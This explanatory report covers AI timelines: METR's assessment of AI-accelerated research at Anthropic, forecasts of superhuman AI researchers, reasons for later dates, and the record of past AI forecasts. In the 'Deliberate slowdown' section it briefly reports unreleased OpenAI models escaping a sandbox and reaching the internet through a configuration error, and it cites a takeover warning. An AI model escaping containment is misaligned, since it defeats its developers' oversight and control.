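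The speed-up might also be limited to work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, while progress in biology may wait on slow and expensive experiments. Even within AI research, some parts may be easier to improve than others. Suppose training a model has two parts that use equal amounts of computation, and AI finds a way to do the first with almost no computation but can't improve the second. The total computation needed falls by half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and they think progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow skills than broadly in the near term. An AI system could then far surpass people at writing code and proving theorems without being superintelligent.

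## Is AI already speeding up the research that produces AI?

Cunningham and colleagues had to judge AI's effect on research from a staff survey and public benchmark scores. METR has since looked much more closely at one company, Anthropic, whose internal data its researchers worked with from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that the company's use of AI was probably the main reason. But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

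### What METR found at Anthropic

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the project. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, staffing figures, and data on training and the company's use of AI. Their main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. Todd's best guess is that the AECI contains more programming and more multi-step tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top scores in Epoch's index.

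Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering the redacted evidence, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

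Outsiders can't see some of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the measurement includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had given a speed-up of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to these newer models.

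METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* sets out the reasoning METR could publish. A hiring spree, a store of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't have sustained it for so long. The acceleration also began at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. That timing fits AI being the main cause, but many other things changed at Anthropic that year, and most of the analysis behind the 80% figure is redacted.

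Anthropic employees told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly as an assistant. One said the company had found very promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. Claude can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that it might soon. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its research work Claude did from start to finish. The share rose from almost none early in 2026 to about a quarter by August, still under human supervision.

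METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computing power or ideas. It found no significant ones, but it changed its mind several times as more information came in, and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. His reasons are plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public for the first time, and evidence of rapid progress tends to attract investors.

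Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. It also reports that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers disagreed with each other about the estimate.

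A doubling has consequences under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Anthropic meets the policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress when progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up below two. Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that, according to a later filing, it has.

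### Why 12-fold productivity isn't 12-fold progress

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported half that for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers. In a 2025 METR experiment, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and its framing, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

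Even accurate answers would not describe the speed of the whole company. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, for a start. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic itself calls almost certainly an overstatement of the true gain. Kwa (2026), writing in a personal capacity at METR, worked out what eight times as much code would mean for research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and AI hasn't sped up the other half, a standard economic formula gives

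8^0.5 = 2.8 times the output.

Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5, because AI tends to write longer code and people now ask it for things they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves.

Progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) takes this into account and works backward from METR's estimate. For overall progress to double while training compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two and a half to three times as fast. She assumes that labor and computing power matter about equally in finding better algorithms, so labor would have to speed up by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, she gets a labor speedup of four to nine times. She then raises this to about ten times because faster research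 uses up the easy ideas sooner.

The same reasoning can start from the polls. Suppose researchers really do work 12 times as fast, but have no more computing power for experiments than they would have had anyway. Better algorithms then arrive √12, or about 3.5, times as fast. If algorithms used to supply half of all progress and training compute the other half, the overall pace becomes

½ × 3.5 + ½ × 1 = 2.2 times the old one.

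The increasing difficulty of finding new ideas would push that lower.

Cotra says her tenfold figure "lines up surprisingly well" with the polls, but other reasonable assumptions give quite different answers. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, that gives labor a little more weight and doesn't treat the growth of training compute separately. With that formula, a 3.5-fold gain for researchers would double the pace of research and development, and a 12-fold gain would nearly quadruple it. The polls therefore can't confirm METR's estimate, because an answer of 12 is consistent with either a doubling of the pace or a much larger increase.

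### From one company's speed to a date

Lifland and colleagues published their revised forecast on November 10. They calculated that METR's findings imply a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone. The arithmetic is roughly

1 + 80% × 0.9 = 1.7,

where 0.9 is the extra speed on Anthropic's index. A speed-up that large puts the world about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the forecasters had run their model with each person's preferred settings. Even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November.

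All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is likely in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) arriving before 2028 at 35–65%, if nobody deliberately slows development. They used several methods to make these forecasts.

| Method | What it extends or assumes | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing research directions keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
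| Staff reports | Self-reported productivity gains keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Claude's share of Anthropic's research work keeps growing | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per index point | Each further point on Epoch's index speeds up research by more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Software improvements alone are enough for an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
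| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 count | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is less convincing than it would be if they used separate evidence. Most depend on Anthropic's figures or on METR's estimate of Anthropic, so one mistake could move several of the dates together. The method with the latest date uses staff reports, which Lifland and colleagues say may be too optimistic. They also think the exponential curve they fitted to those reports may be too cautious.

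The forecasters got the earliest date by running the full model many times and discarding every simulation that didn't match METR's finding. In the remaining runs, the median date for SAR is February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, which is a guess about a past month, the date moved later because those runs gain speed more slowly.

When a model gives something less than a 4% chance and a report then finds it, either the model or the report could be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster trusts the model and starts with a 4% chance of such a speed-up. METR would report it 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The chance that it is real is then

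(4% × 80%) / (4% × 80% + 96% × 10%) = 25%.

Someone who started at 20% would end up at 67%. Lifland and colleagues clearly trust METR's report more than their old model, and they had other evidence too. They looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no strong conclusion.

Their forecasts had previously moved in the opposite direction, toward later dates. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, but by December Lifland didn't expect even the Automated Coder until mid-2032. The forecasts then moved earlier. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median for SAR was about 2030 until he read METR's report, and is now 2027. Because the milestones changed, we can't say exactly how far each person has moved. But their forecasts have moved by years in both directions within 19 months, and could easily do so again.

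Paul Christiano, who founded the organization that METR grew out of, gave a more alarming forecast that month in three days of talks and an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon and said AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. METR's finding supports his claim about how soon rapid progress will come, but not his claim that AI systems could take control.

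Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and he worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gives companies about a one in three chance of building superintelligence within a year. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. He now says he was seriously wrong and that the report moved him a lot toward expecting superintelligence within one to two years. These forecasts aren't independent. Cotra, for example, thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help with her essay, and all of the forecasters were reacting to the same report.

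### Is the speed-up smaller than it looks?

Anthropic may simply have been catching up with its rivals. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders for a while by adopting methods that others have already proved. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier rate may have been unusually low, which would fit with catching up. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the comparison would be misleading.

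The difference matters a lot for the forecasts. If the true speed-up is 1.4 times and AI still accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone has made progress about 1.3 times as fast. That is at the top of the range Greenblatt had expected, so it would hardly justify moving a forecast by years.

Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, but for a different reason. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. He thinks this jump makes the whole trend since October 2025 look steeper than it is. If he is right, growth should have returned to its old rate after Mythos. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this was a reasonable reading of the public models but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. The estimate did rise from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added them, whereas a one-time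 jump would have lowered it. But a change of 0.2 is well within the margin of error, so the rise is only weak evidence against Ord's explanation.

Shlegeris gives Ord a different reply. He says METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the index scores are only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. He may well be right, but outsiders can't confirm it. The economist Karthik Tadepalli has at least used public data to test the idea of catching up. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

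The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano agree that progress has accelerated, but they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. They leave open how much came from AI. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't settle the question, because a company can also spend more on experiments, staff or data. If Anthropic pays for far more computing power to run Claude as a research assistant, an economist could attribute the result to AI or to the bigger budget. A forecaster needs to know whether the gain would continue if the budget stopped growing.

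Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, objects that benchmark scores are a poor guide to real research. In September, OpenAI published data on how often AI completed real tasks of various lengths inside the company, and in November it released a longer series with an updated method. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it announced its Gemini Argon model. Naam finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates of METR's time horizon inferred from Epoch's index are 41 and 33 times longer.

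Some of that gap arises because METR times skilled newcomers, not people who already know the project. If that accounts for a factor of ten, the remaining gap is three- or fourfold, or about two doublings. At one doubling every four months, AI would close it in about eight months. Naam's better evidence is that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, so the gap is widening. But if researchers are giving AI messier tasks as it improves, that could make the growth look slower than it is.

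Naam's figures and METR's finding can both be true. AI that needs checking every 15 minutes can still speed up research considerably, and METR was told that most of the benefit at Anthropic comes from such assistance. But SAR means replacing researchers altogether, which requires much more of AI than assisting them. Naam's data are therefore a stronger objection to the forecast of SAR in 2027 than to METR's estimate of the current pace. He also uses very little data from Anthropic, because the company has published much less than OpenAI about how AI performs on its own research.

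METR's estimate could also be too low. Its researchers saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and evidence that the index sometimes understates real-world gains. For instance, scores on mathematics benchmarks haven't accelerated much, even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems. Scores can understate gains as a benchmark saturates, because a model that already gets nearly everything right has little room to improve. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

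### Which observations would settle the disagreement?

The next few models should help to distinguish Ord's explanation from METR's. If Mythos was a one-time jump, Anthropic's index scores should rise at about the old rate from Mythos onward. If AI is driving the acceleration and its contribution keeps growing, they should rise at least twice as fast. Anthropic will have to make most of these measurements itself, because the best models are unreleased for months, and it will need harder benchmarks.

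Scores from other companies' unreleased models would show whether Anthropic was just catching up. OpenAI and Google also use AI heavily in their research, so if AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, their unreleased models should have started improving faster too. If only Anthropic has sped up, and it slows down once it has a clear lead, catching up becomes the more likely explanation.

To answer Imas and Garicano, Anthropic would have to publish how fast its staff, data spending and computing power for experiments have grown, along with its estimates of algorithmic progress. The analysis McCandlish promised could include some of this. Economists could then calculate how much those inputs alone should have sped up progress, and whether there was any further speedup that could be due to AI.

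An experiment would give the most direct evidence of AI's effect on researchers. Anthropic could give its newest internal model to some teams, chosen at random, and make the others wait two months. METR had to abandon a similar study of software developers because too many of them refused to work without AI, but an employer can decide which tools its staff use. The experiment would measure how much more the newest model helps than the previous one, but not how fast the company as a whole is progressing.

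OpenAI's task data can be used to test the 2027 forecast. The 80% horizon would have to double about five times to get from 16 minutes to an eight-hour working day, or about once every three months between October 2026 and the end of 2027. A system that could replace a research team would probably need to handle projects far longer than a day. If the horizon, measured on a fixed set of tasks, is still under an hour in mid-2027, SAR by the end of that year will look very unlikely.

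## What are the strongest reasons to expect a later date?

The forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 assume that AI keeps improving at least as fast as it has recently. Progress might slow because companies can't keep adding chips and money, or because today's training methods can't produce some of the abilities that research needs. Hospitals, courts and factories might take decades to put AI's abilities to use. Companies or governments might also slow development on purpose, as OpenAI and Anthropic began to do in 2026.

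### Chips, power and money

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That is slower than in 2023, but still a doubling about every nine months.

Spending probably won't keep up with that. NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* gives figures from the broker JM Financial, which expects the four largest US cloud companies to invest about $730 billion in 2026 and $935 billion in 2027, a rise of 28%. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power every year, the 2027 budget would buy

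1.28 × 1.4 = 1.8 times

as much as the 2026 budget. This is a rough figure, since the budgets also pay for buildings and cover only four companies, but it is well below 2.5.

Even a 28% rise depends on lenders. Most of the giant cloud companies now spend more cash than they take in, as Croucher (2026) reports in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, and they increasingly borrow to cover the gap. The European Central Bank expects AI to need annual investment of more than 3% of US GDP from 2025 to 2032, considerably more than earlier major innovations, according to Europa Press' *El BCE ve "paralelismos" entre el auge del endeudamiento de la IA*. Lenders are getting nervous, and bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, yielded almost 18% in late November, according to Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. Voters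 are also an obstacle to new data centers and the power they need. In the November elections, they favored restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers.

None of this had cut chip purchases by then. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. The cloud companies' first spending plans for 2027, due in late January, will be better evidence than share prices.

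Bigger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each tenfold increase in scale lengthens the wait between starting a project and using it, and that investors will want returns before they pay for the next step. Longer training runs have also supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach about nine months and extending them is no longer worthwhile. Companies could make up the difference by using more chips at once, if they can afford them.

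How much would a slowdown in computing power matter? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive an answer from two equations:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of compute for experiments

γ is how strongly the horizon responds to better-trained models, and λ/β is how much efficiency researchers get from more experiments. If both kinds of computing power grow half as fast, the right-hand side of each equation halves, so the horizon also grows half as fast. To check the first equation, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The horizon rose fairly steadily with training computation, though it leveled off a little at the highest levels of computation, and they don't consider the evidence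 decisive.

A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones. The table shows how AI's 80% horizon would grow from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in May 2026 if it doubled every four months until January 2028 and its growth rate then halved.

| 80% time horizon | No slowdown | Growth halves in January 2028 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working week | August 2027 | August 2027 | None |
| One working month | April 2028 | July 2028 | 3 months |
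| One working year | June 2029 | December 2030 | About a year and a half |
| Three working years | January 2030 | December 2031 | About 2 years |

Whitfill and his co-authors used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028, and the older estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. In their projection, AI succeeds at month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and reaches 80% success seven years later than the simple trend suggests. *Slowdown After 2028* describes what might follow if AI has not reached the crucial thresholds by about 2030. Training computation would grow three to four times more slowly, and developers would be running out of natural text to train on. Repeating the roughly six years of scaling since ChatGPT could then take 20 to 25 years.

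Toby Ord expects the slowdown soon, predicting "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026. One reason, which he gave in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, is that halving a language model's remaining error takes about a million times as much computation. Companies have already done that once. If computation grows 2.5-fold a year, another million-fold increase would take 15 years. But that error measures how well a model predicts text, and a modest improvement in prediction can bring a large gain in what the model can do. The first halving helped turn language models from curiosities into systems that write most of Anthropic's code.

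*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* offers another reply. Even if investment stopped rising as a share of the economy, effective computation would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years, because better algorithms multiply it by about three each year and better hardware by 1.4.

The disagreement is about whether algorithms would keep improving at that rate. In Whitfill's model they wouldn't, because only computing power for experiments improves them. He and his co-authors accept that this assumption rules out an explosion driven by software alone. If automated researchers can find better algorithms on a fixed number of chips, most of the delay disappears. Estimates of how well AI labor can replace experiments are inconclusive. If chip sales grew much more slowly for a year or two while capability indexes rose as fast as before, that would be strong evidence against expecting a delay. A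 slowdown in 2028 would matter little to someone who expects SAR in 2027, except that it could delay the later steps to superintelligence.

### Abilities that today's methods may not produce

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has argued for years that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. He left Meta to start a company based on a rival approach, so he now has money as well as his reputation at stake.

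One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. A language model writes its answer in small steps, and if each step has an independent chance *e* of an error that ruins the answer, the chance of getting through *n* steps is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If each step had a 0.1% chance of error, an answer of 10,000 steps would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. Results from 2026 are strong evidence against this argument. Mythos Preview completes about half of software tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours, and these typically involve many thousands of steps. Either fatal errors have become extremely rare or, more likely, the systems correct many of their mistakes.

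LeCun's other main argument is that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. A small child learns how objects behave by watching and handling them, and can then predict what an action will do. LeCun wants AI to learn such a "world model" from video and other sensory data, and to plan with it. His argument is a good reason to expect a later date for HLMI, which includes rewiring houses, but a weaker one for SAR, since AI research happens almost entirely on computers. Companies could also add a world model to their existing systems, in which case LeCun might be right about language models but wrong about the date.

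Other critics point out that AI models lack continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it. After training, a model's internal settings don't change in ordinary use. An AI assistant can keep notes and reread them, but after six months at a firm it doesn't have the instincts an employee would. Frequent new models make up for some of this, though a new general-purpose model knows little about any particular office. This lack of continual learning may help explain why Naam found such short horizons on real tasks inside AI companies.

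The objection with the most support from 2026 is that training may not give AI systems good judgment, which any system would need to reach SAR. Ord thinks reinforcement learning is limited to abilities that a computer can score, and *Slowdown After 2028* adds that training models to reason may mostly bring out abilities they already had. AI systems also did badly in both of METR's November tests of judgment.

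Still, two poor results in one month are weak evidence of how fast judgment is improving, and some Anthropic researchers described early signs that Claude might soon contribute more on its own. A fairer test would have AI systems and experienced researchers each propose experiments, run all of them, and have judges rate the results without knowing who proposed what. To test continual learning, a company could give an AI system an unfamiliar job for six months without retraining it, and compare its progress with a new employee's. If the AI did as well as the people in both tests, this case for a later date would be very weak.

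### Slow change outside the laboratory

In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. People must first invent a method, then turn it into a useful product, then get organizations to adopt it, and each step takes time. Adoption is slowest where mistakes hurt people. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis in hospital patients, which looked accurate to its developer, but outsiders found that it missed about two-thirds of cases.

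This argument is mainly about when AI will affect the world, and it could be right even if superintelligence arrives early. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for a hospital to approve it or a customer to buy it. So SAR could arrive in 2027 and hospitals could still look much the same in 2030.

Slow adoption could still delay superintelligence in two ways. If customers take years to find uses for AI, its developers will have less revenue to buy chips and repay debts. And AI may need experience in real workplaces to learn skills that nobody has written down. A system could become an excellent AI researcher without that experience, but would find it harder to surpass the best surgeons and diplomats.

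Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a coherent thing to forecast. They reject the idea that intelligence is a single quantity on which machines will pass people. They care about power, meaning the ability to change the world, and people get most of theirs from tools. So they think AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections.

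This objection is a problem for the AI Futures Project's definition of ASI, which requires a measurable margin over the best human. It is less of a problem for SAR or Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which depend on whether a system can do particular work. Help from AI also doesn't guarantee that people will keep up. In chess, the best programs no longer gain much from a human partner. If AI systems regularly ran laboratories or businesses better alone than with expert partners, Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison would no longer favor people.

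In a later essay with Kokotajlo and other writers of *AI 2027*, they agreed that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. Their view of the next decade therefore depends partly on such AI not arriving soon, which the history of electricity can't establish.

### Deliberate slowdown

OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and resumed training on October 1, after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28 (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO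 announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). Withholding a model from customers delays its effects and costs revenue, but it doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model for research.

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next base model in January instead of November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

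Outsiders can't check most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as recently as November 9. But the blog also notes that Anthropic's stock market prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real.

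The six-week delay is also probably too short to matter much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic continues its other research during the delay, so it can begin the January run with better methods than it had in November.

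A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. If companies waited 14 days each time, Lifland expects that SAR would arrive about two weeks later and TED-AI about four. Amodei wants the law to require an initial 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months. That estimate generously assumes that the requirement would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. In both cases, the delay is about one waiting period for SAR and nearly two for TED-AI.

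These estimates come from a model made by people who want a much longer slowdown, and an earlier version gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR later reported. But a cruder calculation also gives a short delay. If OpenAI's 11-day pause and Anthropic's six-week pause had each stopped all AI research everywhere, they would have moved the date by less than eight weeks in total. In fact, each pause covered only part of the work at one company, while its rivals carried on.

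The pauses of 2026 therefore make little difference to forecasts that assume nobody slows down. A longer slowdown would make a large difference, and those forecasts say nothing about how likely one is. Take the middle of the AI Futures Project's 35–65% range for TED-AI before 2028, and suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, which would cut the figure to 10%. The forecast of what will actually happen is then

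0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%.

That is 12 percentage points lower than the figure without a slowdown.

A slowdown also becomes more likely as AI becomes more capable. OpenAI's two training pauses came after its models had escaped their restrictions. Better models may cause worse incidents, which could persuade a government to delay SAR.

Industry leaders disagree about how much to restrict AI development. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Such a limit, if enforced, could postpone superintelligence indefinitely. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks many years of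 slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. He expects this to require an agreement with China, because the American lead is too short for the United States to wait that long alone.

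## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

Nobody can fully score forecasts of superintelligence before it arrives, but people have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Forecasters have also made shorter-range predictions about exam results, benchmark scores and company revenues. Some of these predicted too much progress and others too little, though since 2022 forecasters outside the AI companies have mostly predicted too little.

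### Early predictions

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1985, machines still couldn't hold an ordinary conversation.

Other public predictions from that period were optimistic too. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* includes six from before 1980, and all six put human-level AI less than 30 years away. The median for the whole collection is 30 years. If early predictions were no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would be (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%.

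But those six people had chosen to publish a date. Donald Michie's 1972 poll covered about 60 people, and their median answer was 50 years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that most modern surveys give shorter waits, although Michie apparently offered no options between 20 and 50 years. So computer scientists in general may not have been as optimistic as Simon. According to AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, people with exciting dates are still more likely to publicize them, which probably makes published predictions too early by less than a decade.

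### Is human-level AI always 20 years away?

The best-known study of old predictions is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It started with 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, usually the date the predictor gave or the middle of a range.

Experts often disagreed by 50 years about when AI would arrive, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts. In both groups, more than a third of predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away (21 of 62 for experts and 13 of 33 for non-experts). Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The theory fit the data poorly, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

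The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date. It marked 62 predictions as "expert authority", which seems to mean that an expert gave no reasons or that a non-expert relied on experts. I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, but Sarma and colleagues still repeated the original finding in 2026.

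After removing duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries, AI Impacts had 65 predictions, which it grouped by what the forecasters worked on. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers working on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers, though these groups contained only 13 and 16 people. The gap suggests that background affects the dates people give, but it doesn't show whose dates are better. AGI researchers may know more about the problem, or they may have chosen it because they already thought it was nearly solved.

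The finding that predictions cluster around 20 years ahead has held up better. When Armstrong recounted with corrected groups, 36% of all predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% for AGI researchers but 27% for other AI researchers, so "always 20 years away" is an exaggeration. People may be choosing a comfortable distance, since the number of years ahead is similar for predictions made before and after 2000. However, most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another, so one would expect them to be fairly similar.

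By 2012, 15 of the predictions had failed, which shows that some experts were badly overconfident. But until human-level AI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can fail, so we can't tell from these failures whether the typical forecast was too early or too late. Someone who said in 1970 that it would take until 2100 could be wrong by decades without anyone knowing yet.

### Milestones that came sooner than researchers expected

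AI Impacts' surveys also asked about narrower milestones, many of which AI has since reached. Scott Alexander graded the forecasts for 32 of them in *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article in the magazine *Asterisk*. The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 did well, with six milestones arriving before their median date and six after. They correctly predicted that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023.

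The 2022 respondents answered the same questions and did much worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than their median forecast, and none arrived later. They expected it to take until 2027 for AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, though the judges thought a program had reached that level in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, and the judges credited it with five more milestones, which the respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

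The count of nine milestones early and none late is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it seems. No milestone could have counted as late when Alexander published in June 2023, because the earliest median date that could be missed was 2024. One product accounts for five of the nine early arrivals, so they are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones. Alexander also warns that the grading is subjective, and his own tables are inconsistent about whether AI had learned to transcribe speech as well as a person and to reconstruct a scene from video. Without those two milestones, the 2016 group's record would be four early and six late.

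Even so, researchers who thought a poker milestone reached in 2019 was still five years away were not following the field closely. Alexander suspects that they had a habit of calling moderately hard problems five to ten years away, whatever the year. That habit happened to produce accurate forecasts in the 2016 survey but not in the 2022 one. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if researchers had kept predicting that the milestone was the same number of years away.

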